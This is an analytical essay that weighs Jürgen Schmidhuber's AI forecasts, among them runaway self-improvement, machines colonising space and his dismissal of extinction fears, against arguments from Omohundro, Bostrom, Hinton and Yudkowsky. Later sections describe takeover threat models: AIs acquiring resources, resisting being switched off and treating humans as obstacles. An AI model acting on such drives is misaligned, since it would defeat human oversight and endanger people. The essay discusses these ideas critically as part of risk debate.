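In 2006 Schmidhuber expected research on the mathematics of optimal agents to converge with research on practical learning with recurrent networks. He thought AI was becoming a formal science. He argued that a better rule of thumb may replace today's within a year, whereas theorems "are for eternity". The central theory was AIXI, by Marcus Hutter, who worked on one of Schmidhuber's grants. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions that promise the most reward. It is optimal in a precise sense, but Schmidhuber said it was infeasible in practice.

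This theory has had little influence on today's large language models. Engineers train a Transformer to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The combination distantly resembles AIXI, which also predicts and maximises reward. But no theorem guarantees that the trained model is optimal, and engineers keep a change to the method because it does well in tests.

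In his 2006 essay, Schmidhuber argued against a design close to the Transformer, a feedforward network that reads a fixed window of past inputs. He objected that a short window misses distant connections, while a long one needs too many adjustable weights. Transformers also read a fixed window, which can now hold hundreds of thousands of words. His objection doesn't apply to them because they use the same weights at every position, so a longer window needs more computation but few or no extra weights.

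He was right that AI would move toward processing sequences instead of single static patterns. Language models do this, and they take each word they produce back in as input, which creates a kind of loop. But he continued to expect recurrent networks to lead the field. In 2015 he called them "the ultimate NNs" and expected large ones to make speech recognition and language processing "trivial", perhaps soon. In November 2017, months after the Transformer appeared, he was still forecasting LSTM networks the size of a human cortex. His remark to BCG that year has held up better. He said that even without new algorithms, larger networks on faster hardware would produce "lots of superhuman performance results".

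He also expected the code to be simple. At a 2015 panel, he said the program for a truly working AI agent would be short enough for high-school students to play with, so nobody needed to worry about industry monopolising AI. Kyunghyun Cho, one of the organisers, paraphrased the remark in *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* (2015). The code for a small Transformer does fit into a few hundred lines, but computing power turned out to be the scarce resource. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

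### Monkeys before humans

At the same panel Schmidhuber predicted that machines would reach animal-level intelligence in ten years, which meant 2025. His example was the capuchin monkey, which gets a fruit by planning smaller goals, such as walking to the tree, climbing it and grabbing the fruit. Cho was writing from memory, but Schmidhuber sent him corrections on other points and did not correct this one. In 2017 Schmidhuber was less definite about the date, saying in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that he expected monkey-level AI to take "another few years" but not many decades. In his *Scientific American* essay he added that human-level AI might follow soon afterwards.

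No robot came close to a capuchin's all-round ability in 2025. A generous judge could still say that software agents met the deadline, since they also break a task into smaller goals, though they don't do it with a body in a forest, as a capuchin does. The order he expected was also wrong, because AI systems were by then writing working programs, which no monkey can do.

His dates for AI that surpasses humans are vaguer. Axios (2017) gives 2050, citing an interview he gave to *The Guardian*. That December, *The Hindu* summarized his forecast as "two decades", but in the interview itself he said he would be very surprised if there were no AIs smarter than humans "within a few decades". When a Reddit user asked him in 2015 where the field would be in twenty years, he described the hardware of 2035 and then admitted that he had "no idea what is going to happen". None of these statements can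 be proved wrong before the late 2030s.

### Runaway self-improvement

In the 2006 essay, Schmidhuber only asks whether practical Gödel machines will start a runaway evolution of "superminds" in about 2030, so he makes no claim that could turn out false. He committed himself further in the 2011 interview. Asked how probable it was that an AI of human level or below would turn itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days, he answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own work seemed "almost there". A reader who answered the same questions in the comments put the chance at 0.01 percent for hours and 0.1 percent for days, given a human-level AI on a supercomputer with an internet connection.

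The forecast is still open, since a few decades from 2011 means at least the 2030s, but the reason he gave for it has held up poorly. Fifteen years later, the Gödel machine remains impractical because the proofs it needs are hard to construct. Schlak writes that in July 2026 no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI could already improve small parts of its own software, such as code that affects how quickly a model trains. It may be hard to tell when such improvements amount to runaway self-improvement. In a survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen (2026) finds that hardly anyone works on measuring self-improvement well enough for governments to rely on the results.

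Schmidhuber now puts more emphasis on hardware. In September 2026 he wrote that software-based self-improvement had become practical, but that "full" self-improvement will also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world. He explained to Schlak that once robots can operate the machines and tools that only humans can use now, they can build more robots, and a "civilization of machines" can copy and improve itself.

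This fits poorly with a rise to superhuman level within hours or days, because a chip factory takes years to build, although a program can rewrite itself overnight. Schmidhuber could reply that in 2011 he was talking only about software, and that a program might become far cleverer than any human before it needed new chips. But if hardware is now the "ultimate form of scaling on the path to superintelligence", as he told Schlak, the later part of that path should take much longer than days.

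### Were his dates earlier or more precise than other people's?

Vinge and Kurzweil published dates before Schmidhuber did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be technically possible within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil forecast in 1999 that machines would reach human level by 2029. Both forecasts give earlier dates than the 2050 that Axios attributes to Schmidhuber, and are easier to check than "a few decades".

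His forecast was also not far from the middle of expert opinion by the 2010s. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when there would be an even chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 overall and 2050 among the most-cited researchers.

Schmidhuber's former student Shane Legg of DeepMind answered the same interviewer's questions in 2011 with specific probabilities. Legg gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. Schmidhuber's forecast is harder to score because his "high" could mean 60 percent or 95 percent.

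Experts still disagree widely. The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). The computer scientist Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, told Schlak in July 2026 that he saw about a 10 percent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. Five years from then is 2031, almost exactly the date Schmidhuber had asked about in 2006. If self-improving AI arrives then, Schmidhuber will have picked a good date, though Clune expects it to come from programs that experiment on their own code, not from Gödel machines.

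## Why does he expect AI to leave for space, and does that answer fears of extinction?

Schmidhuber expects most superhuman AIs to leave Earth because nearly all the energy and raw material they could use is in space. He offers this forecast as reassurance, arguing that machines with the whole solar system open to them would have little reason to fight humans over one small planet.

### Why leave Earth?

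In the closing pages of his *Annotated History*, Schmidhuber starts from sunlight. Earth, he writes, receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, and this is correct. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R at distance d, so the share of the light that it catches is

πR² / 4πd² = (6,371 km / 149,600,000 km)² / 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Space is also easier on robots than on people. A robot needs no air or food and can spend a century switched off, although a computer in a vacuum can cool itself only by radiating heat away.

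The rest of his argument is about selection. Some AIs may stay because life on Earth fascinates them, but he thinks those that don't go where the resources are "won't have an impact". Those that leave can use the resources they find to build more and bigger AIs, which can do the same. Nearly all AI would then end up in space, even if only a few AIs had wanted to go. This reasoning is sound if at least one AI is able and inclined to multiply without limit and nothing stops it.

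He expects the growth to come from self-replicating robot factories, beginning in the asteroid belt. Repeated doubling makes this less fantastic than it sounds. The belt contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes of material. If a 40-tonne factory and all its copies could each make one copy a year, they would use all of it in 56 years.

### How far, and how fast?

Schmidhuber expects the machines to transform the galaxy within "a few hundred thousand years". The far edge of the Milky Way is about 77,000 light-years from the Sun, so reaching it in 300,000 years would require an average speed of about a quarter of the speed of light. Voyager 1, at 17 kilometres per second, would need almost 1.4 billion years.

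In a 2017 TEDx talk, transcribed on Amara, he said that AIs would travel by radio from sender to receiver, as they already did in his lab. They would move at the speed of light, but only to places that already had a receiver, so expansion could go no faster than the probes carrying the first receivers. If the probes flew ten light-years at half the speed of light, then spent twenty years building the next generation, they would average the required quarter of the speed of light. A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as the world uses in eight days, and it would also have to brake. No known law of physics forbids this, but nobody has built an engine that comes close to reaching that speed.

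His forecast for the universe has a more basic problem. He multiplies its present age of 13.8 billion years by four, to get about 55 billion, and writes that intelligence will by then permeate "the visible cosmos". The most distant matter we can see is now about 46 billion light-years away. But the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and on the standard model a probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. The reachable share of the visible volume is

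(16.5 / 46)³ ≈ 0.046

or less than 5 percent. At a quarter of the speed of light the probes would get a quarter as far, and the share would fall below a tenth of a percent. Schmidhuber also writes of "the reachable universe", which is the defensible version. At close to light speed, the machines could cover most of that by his date.

### What could anyone see by 2040?

Nobody can check a forecast about the galaxy, but people could observe its early steps. These would include solar-powered computers in orbit, a factory on the Moon or an asteroid that makes parts from local material, and a set of machines that can build a complete copy of itself.

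Only the orbiting computers have begun to appear. Starcloud, which Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* mentions as a start-up building data centres in space, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. This slightly supports his premise about energy, since constant sunlight is the main reason for putting computers in orbit, but people are sending them there for their own use.

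Off-world factories are still only planned. Clark describes a study of how to start an industry on the Moon with 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment, which he estimates would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion to launch. The machines could not fully copy themselves at first but would develop that ability in stages. The smaller version would produce an industry about a hundredth the size and delay its benefits by eight years. Spacecraft have so far brought back less than 130 grams of asteroid material.

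The danger depends partly on whether AI or robotics advances first. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that robots building robots will take off later than AI improving AI, and more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to make millions of robots. Schmidhuber's view of robotics supports this argument. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he told an audience in Spain that no robot can do what a twelve-year-old does with a football, and that nothing in technology comes close to the human hand. If robotics does lag behind AI, superhuman AIs would spend their first years, perhaps decades, on Earth, dependent on the same mines, power stations and chip factories as everyone else.

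### What he has said about danger

In the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, the interviewer asked how probable it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity. Schmidhuber joked that it was "Low for the next few months". His answer did not cover later years, though he also gave a high probability to very rapid self-improvement within decades.

He was more serious about attempts to guarantee that only provably friendly AIs would exist, which he said "seem doomed". Once somebody publishes the code for a practical self-improving machine, he argued, many users will give it many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which AIs multiply. He said of which values are good that "the survivors will define this in hindsight", a view he repeated in 2012. This is not reassuring for humans, because nothing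 in his argument makes them likely to be among the survivors.

In 2011 he expected AIs and humans to have conflicting goals, but by 2017 he sounded much calmer. When The Hindu asked whether humans could be exterminated like the Neanderthals, he said no, because people are much smarter than frogs and there are still lots of frogs. He made the same comparison with ants in other interviews of those years. He said that people should fear those who share their goals, because they have to fight over them, and he expected AIs to be mostly interested in other AIs, with goals too different from ours for a conflict.

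The subject became front-page news in 2023, when more than 1,100 prominent people in technology signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, according to Fortune (2023). In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning that AI might take over. Schmidhuber told *The Guardian* that month that such fears were misplaced and that "you cannot stop it", as Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose threat to humanity?* reported. He said countries with different goals would not join a moratorium. He also argued in *Forbes* that people can use bad actors' own tools against them, and he suggested in a podcast that some who signed the letters just wanted attention. Michael I. Jordan made a similar charge in October 2026 against young employees who resign from AI companies, as Cerf reports. Such motives, even if real, don't determine whether a warning is correct, and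 Schmidhuber has his own stake through his post at Sakana AI.

When asked in the 2024 talk whether he had any reassuring words about losing control of AI, he said he didn't exactly, but saw little reason to worry. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he argued that superintelligent AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and so would want to protect life. In 2026 he has mostly talked about what AI will be able to do. He told Der Spiegel (2026) that the only limits on self-improving AI are the speed of light and the available computing power.

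Over these fifteen years he has defended three independent claims: AI is unlikely to exterminate humanity, nobody can stop its development, and it is acceptable for machines to surpass humans. The first needs the most support, and his main argument for it is his forecast that AI will leave for space.

### Would the machines leave us alone?

The example of frogs weakens Schmidhuber's reassurance, because many amphibians are dying out even though nobody wanted to exterminate them. Jennifer Luedtke and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that about two in five amphibian species are at risk of extinction, a higher share than for mammals, birds or reptiles. Farming and logging destroy their habitats, and the trade in live animals has helped to spread a fungus that has probably wiped out some 90 species. Schmidhuber conceded to *The Hindu* that humans have wiped out many species by accident,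 but immediately added that there would at least be no war of the kind seen in films. That does not answer the fear that AI could cause human extinction by accident.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal, whether proving theorems or making paper clips, has a reason to acquire resources and protect itself, even if it has no feelings about humans. It can do more toward its goal with more energy and material, and can do nothing if someone switches it off. Nick Bostrom later developed this argument. Hinton argues along similar lines in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, where he warns that such subgoals could lead AIs to see humans as obstacles. This is a direct objection to Schmidhuber's point about shared goals, because AIs and humans can need the same electricity even if they have no goals in common.

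The abundance of resources in space does not remove the risk of extinction, because an AI has to start from Earth, where the mines and factories are. If the machines later "transform the solar system", as Schmidhuber forecasts, they might surround the Sun with collectors and leave Earth in the dark. They would have to give up only half a billionth of the sunlight to spare Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, argued in 2024 that an AI would not spare Earth just because the loss was small. He pointed out that the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and that a billionaire does not give someone $77 just because they want it.

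That reply shows that an AI wouldn't necessarily leave humans the planet just because it would lose little by doing so. Even slight concern for humans would be enough, though, just as people who care about wildlife pay for nature reserves. In 2011 Schmidhuber said that nobody could guarantee that AI would care about humans.

His answer to fears of extinction relies on curiosity, which he has worked on since 1990: AIs will protect life because it interests them. But in the *Annotated History* he predicts this interest only until they fully understand life. His theory requires this limit, because a curious agent of his design loses interest in whatever it has learned to predict. By his own account, then, the protection ends. Scientists' interest also doesn't always benefit what they study, as with laboratory mice.

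### Rival AIs, weapons and customers

Schmidhuber's selection argument makes the early period look worse for humans. Suppose two groups of AIs each double their industry every year, but one starts with twice as much because it took over farmland and power stations that the other left to humans. It will stay twice as large as long as both keep doubling. If resources decide which values survive, as he said in 2011, restraint toward humans is a handicap just when humans are most exposed, though the handicap becomes trivial once the machines have the asteroid belt.

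He expects many AIs with different goals, and considers a single all-powerful one unrealistic. A reader of the 2011 interview saw a contradiction here, since an AI that became massively superhuman overnight might have no rivals left. Another replied that the world is a big place and that an AI without robots could run into many practical obstacles. Schmidhuber now thinks full self-improvement needs new hardware too. If so, the second reader has the better case, because the leader would improve more slowly and others would have time to catch up. But slower growth would also keep AIs on Earth longer, so if he uses it to defend a balance among many AIs, he can rely less on their early departure.

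A balance of power among AIs would not necessarily protect humans either. For that, some of the AIs would have to be on our side. Rival empires have often kept each other in check while ruining the people whose land they fought over.

The same doubt applies to misuse by people. In 2024 Schmidhuber said that nobody could prevent it, because there is no "us", only eight billion different opinions, and countries at war will use whatever helps them. Using AI against bad actors should work where defence is as quick and cheap as attack. For example, a defender who finds a software flaw first can repair it. AI defence is less promising against an engineered virus, which could spread in weeks while factories need months to produce a vaccine.

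He also said he worried much more about hydrogen bombs, which could destroy most of civilisation within two hours. The comparison is fair for the drones of 2024, but it doesn't cover the superhuman AI he expects within decades, which is what Hinton and others are warning about.

His remaining argument is commercial. He estimates that about 95 percent of AI research aims to make human lives easier, since companies can sell only what customers think is good for them. This does push companies toward useful and obedient products, though he had joked in 2017 that AI research was also about making people "more addicted to their smartphones". But he expects AIs that set their own goals, not these products, to colonise the galaxy. He says that AIs without this freedom will never be as smart, but customers would have little influence over the ones that have it.

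### Can anyone stop it, and should they want to?

According to Fortune, Hinton agreed with Schmidhuber in 2023 that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", but still called AI an existential risk that deserved a lot of work immediately. So even if nobody can stop AI, that is no reason to relax. If anything, being unable to stop a dangerous technology makes it more worrying.

The claim may also be too strong. Schmidhuber argues that countries have different goals, but even rival governments share the goal of preventing an AI takeover and ought to be able to cooperate on it. If AI takes over, Hinton said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan, "it will be bad for all of us". In 2011 Schmidhuber also imagined that anyone could run a self-improving AI once the code was public, but the most capable systems need enormous data centres, which governments can find and regulate. Slowing or inspecting a few companies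 would be easier than stopping everyone, though a treaty would still be hard to agree and to enforce.

*‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Five days later, the headline of an interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted Hinton as saying that he is not a "doomer" and sees a 1 percent chance that AI will destroy us. At that figure, he and Schmidhuber could both call extinction unlikely. They differ over what follows, because a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, which is ample reason for precautions. Jordan also dismisses the danger, but he does so because he regards superintelligence as science fiction. If he is right, Schmidhuber's forecast is wrong.

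Schmidhuber also claims that being surpassed is acceptable, which no evidence can settle. In the TEDx talk he said that humans would not remain "the crown of creation", but that there was beauty in being part of a process that leads the cosmos toward greater complexity. He compares the present with the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago and calls it a privilege to witness. In 2024 he predicted that people would keep inventing "luxury jobs" that involve other people, and would not mind that smarter beings were busy elsewhere.

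One can find this attractive and still object to extinction, since humans could lose first place and still live well. His remark about survivors doesn't help decide whether extinction is objectionable, because he is only predicting who will write the history of ethics, and a regime that had murdered all its opponents could make the same prediction.

Many people would consider a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing a poor exchange for humanity. Schmidhuber answers that simple conscious machines have existed since 1991. An agent that learns to predict its surroundings also forms a model of itself, because it is always present in its own data, and he considers it self-aware when it uses that model to plan. This is a reasonable account of how a machine can represent itself. But philosophers disagree about whether such a machine also feels anything, and his optimism about a universe without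 us depends on the answer.
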